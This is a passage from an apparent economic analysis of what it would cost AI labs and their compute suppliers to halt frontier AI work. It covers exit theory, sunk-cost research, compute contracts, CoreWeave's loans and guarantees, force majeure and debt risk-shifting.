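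These numbers overstate the likely shortage. Thomas' figures imply that developers have planned nearly 390 gigawatts across the country, while JLL expects the world to add only about 100 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030. Most of the planned sites would never have opened anyway. Thomas notes that the governors promised pauses until new rules are ready, not permanent bans, and that the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction are less exposed. New York's moratorium, which began in July, was for one year (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*).

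A pause on construction would make it easier for a single firm to find a taker for its finished sites, because its competitors could build fewer of their own. On-site gas plants that already have air permits should also become more valuable, since Thomas expects new governors to delay or block some pending permits. But the same scarcity may lead a firm that might want to resume later to keep its sites and use them for inference. If it gave up a connected site, it could have to wait until the 2030s for another, and AEP Ohio makes customers who give up capacity wait before they can apply for more.

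If AI training were halted, the labs could keep replacing old inference chips with better ones in their existing data centers. Those data centers would stay in demand, but a pause on building new ones would matter less if the labs also cut their chip orders.

A general halt would remove most of the scarcity. All 36 projects in AEP Ohio's study are data centers, and many would leave the queue. Factories, housing developments and ordinary cloud companies could then get power more quickly, and would have less reason to pay extra for a site that already has it. If the state pauses on data center construction were still in force, a cloud company that could not build a new data center would be more willing to convert an AI hall. But an AI hall can use most of its power for ordinary servers only if the owner builds more floor space beside it, and the pauses might forbid that too.

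## Do firms with redeployable assets give up failing projects more readily?

In theory, a firm whose chips, buildings and power have other uses should find it easier to stop a bad project, but only if its managers consider the income they give up by continuing. Research by economists on how firms leave businesses, and by psychologists on how people drop projects, suggests that redeployability helps somewhat. Nearly all of this research concerns projects that were doing badly, so it may not apply to dangerous AI work, which might be very profitable.

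### Why a firm may be right to wait

Firms often stay in business for long periods despite operating losses, as Dixit noted in *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992). His earlier paper, *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), explains why without assuming that managers make mistakes. In its model, a firm pays to enter a market where revenue rises and falls unpredictably, and if it leaves, it must pay the entry cost again to return. The firm should therefore bear some losses to keep the chance of benefiting from a recovery. The more of the entry cost it would lose by leaving, the larger the losses it should accept.

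In one of Dixit's examples, entry costs $4 and running the business costs $1 a year. Revenue has no trend but typically varies by about 10 percent a year, and the interest rate is 2.5 percent. A firm that gets nothing back when it leaves should enter once revenue reaches $1.47 a year and stay until revenue falls to $0.77. The other rows of the table come from solving the same equations for a firm that recovers part of its $4.

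| Share of the $4 recovered on leaving | Revenue at which the firm enters | Revenue at which it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.47 | $0.77 |
| Half | $1.39 | $0.84 |
| Three-quarters | $1.33 | $0.90 |
| All | $1.10 | $1.10 |

If the firm can recover its full $4 investment, it leaves as soon as revenue no longer covers its running costs and the interest on that money. But most of this change comes from recovering the last quarter of the investment, so a firm that would lose even a small part of it still has a good reason to wait.

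If the firm's whole $4 investment lost value in the proportions estimated earlier for chips, it would leave at about $0.97 in a single-firm halt, $0.88 in a training halt and $0.78 in a general halt. These figures overstate the case for waiting, because Dixit's firm owns an asset that never wears out, while an accelerator lasts only a few years and gives its owner less time to benefit from a recovery.

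The model also shows that redeployability has little effect on whether a firm gives up a profitable project. A firm earning $3 a year would continue its project in every row of the table. For a lab whose risky models sell well, a good rental market for its chips may not matter at all unless the lab also puts a high value on avoiding harm.

Research projects may be easier to drop than factories. In *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, Weeds (1999) modeled research with unpredictable outcomes and found that a firm may do best to abandon it quickly as its prospects worsen, sometimes while it still expects a profit. Frontier AI development is partly research of this kind, but it also resembles Dixit's factory, since a lab that leaves may have to spend heavily to catch up if it returns.

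### When past spending is relevant

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argued in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that a rational manager can have good reasons to react to past spending. They grouped these reasons under information, reputation, and limits on money and time.

Past spending can indicate how much work remains. A lab that has paid for nine-tenths of a training run needs only the last tenth to get a model. A reputation for dropping projects easily can also make partners reluctant to rely on a company. And a company that has spent most of its budget may be unable to afford a new project. Redeployable hardware eases the budget problem, since the lab can move its chips to another project or rent them out, but it doesn't change how much work remains or how partners react to dropped projects.

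People may also stick with a project because they have forgotten why they chose it and take its cost as a sign that it once looked promising. In *Mnemonomics* (2011), an experiment on this theory, people favored projects with high sunk costs when their memory of the details was limited, and projects with low sunk costs when it was not. A large lab keeps records of its reasons, so it should have less need to judge a project by what it has already spent.

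Firms may also persist with a project because they are choosing between things that are hard to compare, such as safety and market position. Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie suggest that people who cannot fully rank their options may reasonably stick with an earlier choice to stay consistent, according to IESE, the business school where Müller-Trede teaches. A lab's leaders might therefore keep to their plan even if they could rent out their chips for a good price.

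### What firms did when they could move their resources

*Entry, exit, and the potential for resource redeployment* (Lieberman, Lee and Folta, 2017) is the most direct field test. It followed 163 telecommunications and internet firms that entered new product markets 1,575 times between 1989 and 2001. By 2003, 481 of those entries had ended in exit. The study counted how many of each firm's other businesses were related to the new one, on the theory that staff and equipment move more easily between related businesses. The last column below combines the study's figures to show how many of all the entries ended within five years.

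| Related businesses in the firm | Entries | Later abandoned | Of those abandoned, gone within five years | Of all entries, gone within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 305 | 46% | 68% | 31% |
| One | 300 | 30% | 79% | 24% |
| Two to four | 468 | 28% | 76% | 21% |
| Five or more | 502 | 24% | 92% | 22% |

Firms with many related businesses gave up less often, but when they did, they gave up sooner. Lieberman and colleagues think this is because a related business benefits from sharing resources with the rest of the firm, which is a reason to keep it, but the firm can also quickly use those resources elsewhere if the business disappoints.

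This evidence for redeployment is weaker than it first appears. Even within five years, firms with no related businesses had abandoned more of their entries. The data also don't show how profitable each business was or where its resources went. Timing could also explain some of the speed, because an entry made in 2000 could appear in the data only as a fast exit or as no exit. If firms with many related businesses made more of their entries late, their exits would look faster than they were.

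The pattern was clearest among businesses that firms had built themselves. Of those they later abandoned, 61 percent were gone within three years if the parent had five or more related businesses, compared with 35 percent if it had none. Acquired businesses showed no clear pattern. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that a firm can often sell an acquired business to outsiders, so it depends less on having its own use for the resources. By the same reasoning, a lab that stopped while others continued would depend more on having other work for its Trainium chips than for its Nvidia chips.

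The paper also compares two failures at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. P&G dropped its Olay cosmetics line within two years of launch, having lost little beyond $40 million in advertising, because the staff and production lines could go back to its other makeup brands. Olestra, a fat substitute, had cost it $500 million over 25 years. P&G had no other use for the new Olestra factory, and took about six years after the product's regulatory approval to sell the factory for a fraction of its cost. The contrast fits the theory, but P&G also had another reason to be patient with Olestra, because it had expected the product to bring in $1 billion a year.

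Other studies disagree about whether firms are more or less likely to leave related businesses, and about half found no effect. Jonathan O'Brien and Timothy Folta tried to separate the influences in *Sunk Costs, Uncertainty and Market Exit* (2009). According to Lieberman and colleagues, they found that firms were less likely to divest technology-intensive business units, presumably because more of the investment in them was sunk. After allowing for profitability, firms were also less likely to leave related businesses, except when uncertainty was high, which made them more likely to leave. AI is both technology-intensive and uncertain, so the first finding suggests that a lab would be less likely to leave a business, while the last suggests that it would be more likely to leave a related one.

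Physical assets are a closer comparison to data centers. Folta and Sohl (2021) studied retail companies around the world that could turn a store over to another of their chains. Companies were more likely to leave a market when converting the stores was cheap, selling them to outsiders was costly, and they had a better use for the space. The effect depended on a combination of these conditions, which suggests that being able to reuse an asset is not enough by itself. *Portfolio Entrepreneurs' Behavior and Performance* reports similar evidence from more than 5,700 entrepreneurs. Those who could move resources between several companies found it easier to close new ones that failed early.

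Redeployability can also encourage firms to start risky projects. In one version of Lieberman and colleagues' model, a firm that can recover its whole investment should enter a business even if it expects the business to lose money on average, because it will keep the business only if it turns out well and will otherwise get its money back. General-purpose compute may therefore lead labs to try more dangerous lines of work and also make those lines easier to drop.

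### Why people continue anyway

Psychologists have found that people take past spending into account even when they have no good reason to. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 percent complete when another firm began selling a better and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10 percent of the budget to finish. Another 60 students considered the same rival plane in a scenario where the company had not yet spent anything, and only 10 of them would invest $1 million to start.

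The comparison mixes past spending with how close the project is to completion. In the first version, the last payment produces a finished plane, which could be worth something even in a poor market. Arkes and Blumer ran another version in which starting from nothing cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes, but this still did not separate the two influences. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated them in 1993 and found that closeness to completion mattered much more than the money spent. If that holds for AI, a lab would find it hardest to stop late in a training run, regardless of how much it could earn by renting out its chips.

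Arkes and Blumer's theater experiment avoids this problem. They randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay full price or receive a discount. Full-price buyers used an average of 4.1 tickets in the first half of the season, compared with 3.3 for those who got discounts, but the difference was no longer significant in the second half. In another of their questions, about a third of students chose a ski trip they expected to enjoy less because it had cost more, whether or not they had studied economics.

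Later work suggests the effect is real but often small. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a question about attending a football game in freezing weather with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. People who had paid for their ticket were keener to go than people who had got it free, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. The gap between Arkes and Blumer's two groups of imaginary executives was much larger.

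Real executives show the effect too. Guenzel's *In Too Deep* studied takeovers in which the buyer paid with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between the signing and the completion of the deal, the buyer paid more by chance. Buyers at the 75th percentile of these chance price changes were 8 to 9 percent less likely, in relative terms, to sell the acquired business later than buyers at the 25th percentile.

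This is probably the best evidence of how sunk costs affect large companies, because chance rather than the buyers' optimism set the difference in price. The companies could have sold these businesses, so an outside market does not remove the effect. The effect fell by 30 to 50 percent once the chief executive who had made the deal left, and it was stronger in companies with plenty of money. Both findings are discouraging for AI, because the people who ordered the compute still run many of the companies and the largest buyers are rich.

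### Does it help to put a price on the alternative?

The students who ran the imaginary airline weren't told what else they could do with the last of the money. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found in *Opportunity Costs and the Framing of Resource Allocation Decisions* (1986) that people were less inclined to continue a losing project when told what they would give up by doing so. Mark Keil, Duane Truex and Richard Mixon found in *The Effects of Sunk Cost and Project Completion on Information Technology Project Escalation* (1995) that people were also less willing to continue a troubled software project when they had another one to fund instead.

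These decisions were hypothetical, with no careers or fortunes at stake, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be at a lab. But they suggest that managers are most likely to drop a failing project for an alternative when they can see the alternative clearly. Accelerators are unusual in this respect because several companies publish rental prices for them. A finance chief can work out every day what a cluster would earn from another tenant, whereas P&G had no such figure for the Olestra factory.

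In a single-firm halt, people inside the company who wanted to stop could use the published price as a strong argument. In a training halt, the argument would be weaker because managers could still compare training with inference, but rents would be lower. A general halt would remove the alternative and most of the rent, so managers would learn from the published price mainly how much they were about to lose.

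### Spending that has no second use

A lab also invests in assets it cannot rent out. Its trained models, knowledge of which methods work, research teams and reputation are all somewhat specific to the line of work that produced them. Nobody publishes what these assets cost, but the figures for a one-gigawatt site allow a rough estimate.

Suppose a lab paid about $40 billion for such a site and has used it for one line of development for two years. If chips last five years, buildings 20 and the power supply 25, the site has depreciated by about $11 billion. Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour adds $1 billion, so the lab has in effect turned $12 billion of hardware and power into models and knowledge. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing several leading models. Adding staff in that proportion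 brings the total to between $16 billion and $23 billion.

About $29 billion of the site's cost would be left, so the specific spending would equal 55 to 80 percent of what remains in the hardware. The lower end is more likely today because computing budgets have grown faster than research teams. If the lab used half the site to serve customers, as OpenAI did with its fleet in 2025, the range would fall to about 30 to 40 percent.

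For a lab that rents its compute, as OpenAI largely does, almost all the spending is specific. The lab mostly gets models and knowledge for its money, while its suppliers keep the chips' resale value.

Past spending of this kind lets a lab continue for less than a newcomer would pay, because the lab has already solved the early problems. In the invented $12 billion example, stopping alone was better by only $0.5 billion, so $1 billion of extra value from the lab's knowledge would reverse the decision.

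How much of the specific part survives depends on who stops:

| | Single-firm halt | Training halt | General halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Still on sale, but rivals release better ones | Still on sale, with no new models to replace them | Almost no permitted use |
| Research knowledge | Loses value as rivals catch up | Partly useful for cheaper inference; the rest keeps for a while | Mostly idle |
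| Research teams | Rivals can hire them for the same work | Can move to inference or safety, with no rival training new models | Many leave the field |
| Reputation | May suffer with customers, may improve with others | Little change relative to rivals | Depends on whether customers expect a restart |

A lab that cares most about its research lead might therefore prefer a training halt that binds every lab over stopping alone, even though the shared halt would cause it a larger loss on hardware.

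### Why organizations abandon AI systems

Hardware has played a minor part in most known decisions to abandon AI systems. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents. Ethical concerns contributed in 81 cases, while a lack of money, computing power or expertise contributed in only four. However, the database collects controversies, and 85 percent of these systems were already in use when their owners withdrew them, so many ethical objections are to be expected.

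Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI. Respondents described 12 systems that their organizations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been. Technical problems in development were a factor in 14 of these 17 cases, limited resources in nine and ethical concerns in three. Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to stop. The sample is very small, and none of the systems resembled a frontier model with its own data center. Most were modest, such as chatbots and tools for summarizing text.

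Even so, the survey suggests that redeployable compute could help to end a project. When resources are scarce, a team can stop because another team needs them, and nobody has to defend the decision on ethical grounds. Cost and ethical concerns can both bear on a decision to stop, as when Stanford University withdrew its language model Alpaca. Critics had objected that the model produced misinformation, but according to Chappidi and Singh, the university's public statement mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

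## What do compute contracts and loans require if the work stops?

A lab that stops a line of AI work may still have to pay for the equipment. Labs rent much of their compute from cloud providers, which use the rent to pay their own lenders, landlords and chip suppliers. None of these companies lose money if a lab changes what it runs but keeps paying. If the lab stops paying, its provider must find the money elsewhere or miss its own payments.

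### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI Compute Contracts* (2026) puts the face value of OpenAI's contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. Microsoft, the third-largest buyer, has signed contracts worth $70.9 billion.

Anthropic disclosed many of its contract terms in October and November, when it filed to go public. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the November 10 version of the filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations running to 2045. About half of that is rent on leases that had not started by the end of September. Anthropic can terminate some of those leases, and others depend on the landlord getting permits or financing, so the total overstates what it would owe if the work stopped.

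Anthropic's firmest promises are minimum-spending agreements with three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts their total at $276.2 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains how Anthropic could leave each agreement and describes a much looser arrangement with SpaceX.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
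|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

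If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, as in a take-or-pay contract. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including all three minimums, and another $218 billion as partly cancelable.

The SpaceX deal has become harder to leave as it has grown. In May, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, and the agreements lock both companies in until January or March. But if Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would owe at most about $22 billion for December through June, so stopping would save most of the $120.5 billion.

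Anthropic can afford the three minimums from its existing business. The minimums average about $34 billion a year, and its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Its other commitments are harder to cover. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, it would fall almost $50 billion a year short of those payments, before staff costs.

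Anthropic could cancel the SpaceX agreements and some leases, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could probably halt training for a year or two while still serving customers. A permanent halt would be much harder unless its suppliers agreed to smaller contracts or its revenue grew despite the halt.

Revenue might also fall. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic alone stopped training, these customers could move to rivals with newer models, and Anthropic would still owe the same minimum payments. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Amodei has said that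 the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects. That provides some margin, but even that scenario presumably includes better models to sell.

OpenAI filed for a share sale confidentially in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), so it has published no equivalent list of terms. AIStockWire searched suppliers' filings and company announcements and could find no cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, so OpenAI may have generous exit rights or none.

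OpenAI told shareholders that at the end of 2025 it had promised cloud providers about $665 billion through 2030, according to 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. That averages $133 billion a year, more than four times the revenue OpenAI expected for 2026. (In July its investor presentation showed $856 billion of compute spending, up from $600 billion in February, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, but those were plans, and a company can cut a plan.)

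OpenAI could not pay these sums if a halt stopped its growth, whatever the contracts require. It had a little over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. Oracle would suffer most, because AIStockWire counts roughly $300 billion in compute contracts for it, all with OpenAI. Oracle would have to accept less money or find other tenants. A strict contract gives a lab a reason to continue only while the lab has some prospect of paying.

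### Can the lab use or resell what it has paid for?

Anthropic's contracts set minimum amounts of spending, which it can meet by using compute to serve customers as well as to train models. A lab that moved its rented chips from training to inference would still be spending toward the same minimum. This is the easiest form of redeployment because it doesn't require permission to re-let the chips.

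Reselling the capacity is more difficult. Amazon's standard cloud agreement forbids customers from reselling its services, although a customer as large as Anthropic negotiates its own terms. The Information found AI start-ups renting out spare servers, so their providers evidently allowed it. Tenants who lease whole data centers often resell the capacity as cloud compute. A lab with no right to resell could still sell the chips' output, for example by hosting other companies' models. That would help in a single-firm halt. It would help less in a training halt, because every lab would have spare chips, and very little in a general halt.

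Some of Anthropic's suppliers also give it a reason to keep growing. Zinner reports that Google has offered up to $20 billion of further financing if Anthropic meets conditions that include revenue targets, and that Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If Anthropic halted its work, it could lose access to much of this $35 billion just as its revenue slowed. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, so they have more interest in its growth than an ordinary supplier would.

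The chipmaker Broadcom has gone further and agreed to finance the rent on its own equipment. According to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), Anthropic can pay its quarterly chip rent with up to $42 billion of promissory notes. They carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt. A billion dollars of deferred rent would grow in five years to about $1.6 billion at 9 percent and $1.9 billion at 13 percent. The notes could help Anthropic through a short halt, but after a long one it would owe far more than the original rent, for chips that had lost most of their value.

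### How CoreWeave's loans work

CoreWeave has the most detailed public loan agreements of any neocloud. It sets up subsidiaries to hold particular customer contracts. A subsidiary borrows to buy the GPUs, and the customer's payments go into an account used to repay the lenders before anyone else. CoreWeave draws the loan in stages as it builds. In 2025, for example, it announced a $2.6 billion loan to provide computing for OpenAI.

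*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares seven of these loan agreements, using CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator. The loans cover 60 to 90 percent of the equipment's cost, at interest rates 2.25 to 13 percentage points above an overnight lending benchmark. CoreWeave gets better terms when its customers are more creditworthy. Under one agreement, lenders finance 90 percent of the cost for one group of contracts, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75 percent for another, reportedly OpenAI's.

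Two of the older loans have a coverage test. The cash that CoreWeave expects from the customer contracts must be at least 1.40 times the remaining payments on the loan. Suppose the contracts will bring in $14 billion and the subsidiary owes $10 billion, which is exactly 1.40. If the customer's payments fall by a tenth, to $12.6 billion, the subsidiary can owe no more than $9 billion. It must repay enough at once to remove $1 billion of future payments. (A separate limit, based on the depreciated cost of the GPUs, applies if it requires a larger repayment.)

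The four newest loans instead follow monthly schedules fixed at signing. One older loan, DDTL 2.1, combines the coverage test with a minimum schedule. If CoreWeave and a customer agree to shrink, shorten or reprice certain contracts, the minimum stays the same unless the lenders consent to lower it.

This clause affects a lab that wants to stop, even though the lab never signed the loan. Suppose the lab asks CoreWeave to cut a $10 billion contract to $8 billion. CoreWeave might be willing to help a good customer, but it would still owe its lenders the original payments and would have to find the difference elsewhere. It therefore has a strong reason to refuse or to demand a large exit fee.

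Four of the loans also have cash traps. In normal times, money left over after a loan payment goes to CoreWeave's parent company. After a material breach that gives a party the right to terminate the customer contract, it stays in the subsidiary's account for the lenders. If a large customer stopped paying for its compute, the problem could then spread through the company:

1. The breach would trigger the cash trap, and the parent would lose its income from that deal.
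2. The parent would still owe data center rent, interest on its own bonds and payments to equipment suppliers.
3. If the subsidiary ran short, its lenders could turn to the parent, which guarantees all seven loans except one, and guarantees only one of the two borrowers on another.
4. If the parent could not pay either, the lenders could take the GPUs and rent or sell them.

The parent has little capacity to absorb such losses. Its group must repay about $11.0 billion of principal in 2027, up from $6.2 billion in the schedule three months earlier. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43 to 62 percent of the 2027 total is outside the deal loans and not backed by a particular customer contract. As of November, CoreWeave said it was complying with its loan terms, and it had disclosed no cash trap.

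How much lenders would recover from the GPUs depends on who has stopped work. The table applies the earlier estimates of lost chip value to $100 of new equipment, assuming that the customer stops paying immediately and nobody honors a guarantee.

| | Value of the equipment | Lenders' loss on a $70 loan | Lenders' loss on a $90 loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-firm halt | $92–94 | None | None |
| Training halt | $67 | $3 | $23 |
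| General halt | $0–11 | $59–70 | $79–90 |

Lenders who financed 70 percent of the cost would be nearly safe even if all labs stopped training, but their borrowers would not. The loans most exposed to a fall in chip prices are those to borrowers whose customers have the best credit, because the lenders relied on that credit and lent more.

CoreWeave also faces a risk because its data center leases outlast its customer contracts. The leases last 12 to 15 years, but its long customer contracts last four or five, according to a second article by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), *CoreWeave*. It must therefore find new customers for the last seven to 11 years of each lease. It would have many candidates if only one firm halted, but in a general halt it would be paying rent on buildings that hardly anyone wanted, even if every existing customer honored its contract to the end.

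### The October bond sell-off and the Meta loan

In October 2026, investors began to doubt that CoreWeave could meet these obligations. Its bonds and shares fell sharply on October 14, and the cost of insuring its debt against default had been rising that month, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). By October 19 the yield on its bonds had reached 15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Hit 15% as AI Debt Risks Rise* (2026). On November 25 its bonds due in 2031 yielded 17.9 percent and traded at about 74 cents on the dollar.

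CoreWeave's managers responded that they would sell no more unsecured bonds at such yields through 2027. They planned to rely mainly on deal loans, supplier credit, cash flow, and customer prepayments and deposits, including about $9 billion over three months.

If a lab later wants to stop, its prepayments are sunk unless stopping entitles it to a refund. CoreWeave owes refunds mainly when it fails to deliver, and by then it may have spent much of the cash on construction. The lab would have a claim on a company that investors consider quite likely to default.

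In the same month as the 17.9 percent yield, CoreWeave was arranging a loan of about $4.5 billion at only 7 to 7.5 percent, to be secured by GPUs and a contract with Meta. That rate was little higher than the 5.85 percent Meta itself was paying on five-year bonds, so the lenders evidently believed that Meta would pay even if CoreWeave failed.

Lenders who think this way would have little reason to object if Meta alone stopped training AI models, because its advertising business could keep up the payments. They would worry more about OpenAI, whose payments depend on growth and new investment. Even with Meta, the lenders also depend on CoreWeave to deliver, unless the new contract is stricter than an earlier agreement. Cape Fear Advisors points out that under that agreement Meta pays for services it receives and can reclaim prepayments after a long delay.

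Lenders could also find it harder to act together than before. *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026) describes another CoreWeave loan, for $3.1 billion, as the first of its kind that banks syndicated publicly, which lets investors trade it. Public syndication brings in more money, but a company that needs its lenders' consent to change a contract may have to persuade many funds instead of a few banks.

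### Leases and guarantees at other companies

SpaceX has promised to pay for some of its GPUs almost unconditionally. It leases them from a company that the investment firm Apollo manages, and each quarter for five years it pays a twentieth of the financed cost plus interest. SpaceX reportedly owes the rent even if the equipment fails. Stopping work would not reduce these payments, so SpaceX could reduce its loss only by renting the chips to someone else, as it has done with Colossus 1.

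Meta leases the site of its Louisiana data center venture for a fairly short initial period and can choose whether to renew. To reassure the investors who paid for construction, Meta gave them a residual value guarantee of about $28 billion. If Meta leaves and the site is worth less than that, it must make up the shortfall, up to a cap. It might owe $3 billion if the site is worth $25 billion, and as much as $18 billion if the site is worth $10 billion.

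Under the guarantee, Meta's cost of leaving depends on the site's redeployment value. If Meta stopped alone, another AI company would probably want the site, and Meta would owe little or nothing. After a general halt, Meta would owe the most, and its own AI spending would also have become worthless. An unconditional lease costs the same in every kind of halt, and only the income from re-letting changes.

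Google has agreed to back Anthropic's rent at three buildings in Kentucky, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*. The developer TeraWulf is to provide about 401 megawatts for 20 years in return for roughly $19 billion. For the first six years of coverage, Google cannot withdraw from a lease while the Google TPUs in the building can draw at least half of the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment.

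That condition concerns which chips are installed, so Anthropic could apparently meet it whether the TPUs trained models, served customers or sat idle. Replacing most of them with Nvidia chips might end Google's obligation. The guarantee therefore discourages Anthropic from switching the building to other hardware but does little to discourage a halt. If Anthropic alone halted and stopped paying, Google, a competitor, would be well placed to use the capacity itself.

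Nvidia has made a similar promise to CoreWeave. It agreed to pay for capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, under a $6.3 billion take-or-pay order that runs to April 2032, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. This would help CoreWeave if one lab left. But the order is small compared with the $11.0 billion that CoreWeave must repay in 2027 alone, and in a general halt Nvidia would lose most of its own sales. Google and Meta would be more dependable guarantors because they earn so much from advertising.

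### Would a government order excuse the payments?

A force majeure clause excuses a company from performing a contract when an event outside its control, such as a war or flood, prevents it from doing so. Many clauses also list government orders. A lab that halted work by choice could not rely on such a clause.

A government-ordered training halt would probably not excuse a lab from its compute contract. The provider could still supply the servers, and the lab could still pay for them and use them for inference. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a tenant had leased a site in Beverly Hills to sell new cars, then left after the federal government restricted car sales during the Second World War. The California Supreme Court held him to the lease because the site still had value for other business, the landlord had offered to allow other uses, and the tenant could have foreseen the restrictions.

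The more work the chips can still do after a stop order, the harder it is for a lab to escape its contract by arguing that the order destroyed the purpose of renting them. Labs would also struggle to argue that they couldn't have foreseen the order, since their own chief executives have been calling for limits on AI development.

In a general halt, who bears the loss could depend on the wording of the order. If the government forbade labs to run most models but let data centers operate, the provider could still offer its capacity, and a lab with a take-or-pay contract might have to pay for it. If the government instead made data centers switch off their accelerators, the provider would have nothing to offer and the lab might owe nothing. The provider would then have no income to pay its landlord and lenders, and loan agreements seldom allow a borrower to stop paying because of force majeure.

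Courts have ruled differently in similar cases. When Illinois closed restaurant dining rooms in 2020, a bankruptcy court let one restaurant owner pay only a quarter of the rent, because the restaurant could still use about a quarter of its space to prepare takeaway food (*In re Hitz Restaurant Group*). A lab that could use only part of its compute might ask for a similar reduction. But the clothing company Gap still had to pay rent on Manhattan stores it had closed during the pandemic, even though its lease, like the restaurant's, had a force majeure clause.

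In September, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of its Jupiter AI campus in New Mexico, seeking to defer payments if the campus is not ready in 2028. Oracle said that such notices do not by themselves establish a delay. No government had ordered a halt, so the case offers little guidance on how a court would treat one. Dealers were quoting the $18 billion of loans connected with the campus at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, or $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion below face value. That discount gives some idea of what lenders stand to lose, though concern about AI debt in general may explain part of it.

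Customers may be able to leave more easily when it is the provider that cannot perform. Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI can end an order with CoreWeave after a force majeure delay of 30 days and reclaim unused prepaid fees. If a government order delayed new data centers for longer, OpenAI could perhaps drop the affected orders, leaving CoreWeave with the leases and debts. A law that imposed a halt could avoid years of litigation by stating who must keep paying.

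### How debt can make owners prefer the gamble

Debt can also distort the decision whether to stop. In the invented example of the $12 billion cluster, continuing was worth either $12 billion or $1 billion at even odds, an average of $6.5 billion. Stopping alone was worth $7 billion, so an owner without debt would stop.

Suppose the company owes $6 billion against the cluster and the debt is without recourse, meaning the lenders can take the cluster but cannot claim the company's other assets. If the company redeploys the cluster, the lenders get their $6 billion and the shareholders keep $1 billion. If the company continues the project and it succeeds, the shareholders keep $6 billion. If the project fails, the shareholders get nothing and the lenders take the remaining $1 billion.

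| | Lenders receive, on average | Shareholders receive, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm continues | $3.5 billion | $3 billion | $6.5 billion |
| The firm stops alone | $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| All firms stop | $3 billion | Nothing | $3 billion |

Continuing is now worth $2 billion more to the shareholders than stopping, even though it is worth $0.5 billion less in total. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) described this incentive, which economists call risk-shifting. In this example, it changes the owner's choice once the debt exceeds $2 billion, only a sixth of the cluster's cost.

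The lenders in a single-firm halt would instead gain $2.5 billion if the company stopped, and they could offer the shareholders part of that gain. If they cut the debt to $3.8 billion on condition that the company stopped, the shareholders would get $3.2 billion and the lenders $3.8 billion, and both would be better off than if the company continued. One bank could arrange this fairly easily, but hundreds of investors in a traded loan might not agree. If all firms have to stop, no such bargain is possible, because the lenders would also do better if the firm continued.

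A guarantee from a solvent parent removes the incentive to continue. The parent would have to pay the missing $5 billion if the project failed, so continuing would be worth only $0.5 billion to its shareholders, compared with $1 billion from stopping. CoreWeave's parent guarantees most of its deal loans but is under financial strain. A guarantee from a company that might fail removes only part of the incentive. In any case, CoreWeave's customers choose what to run on the chips.

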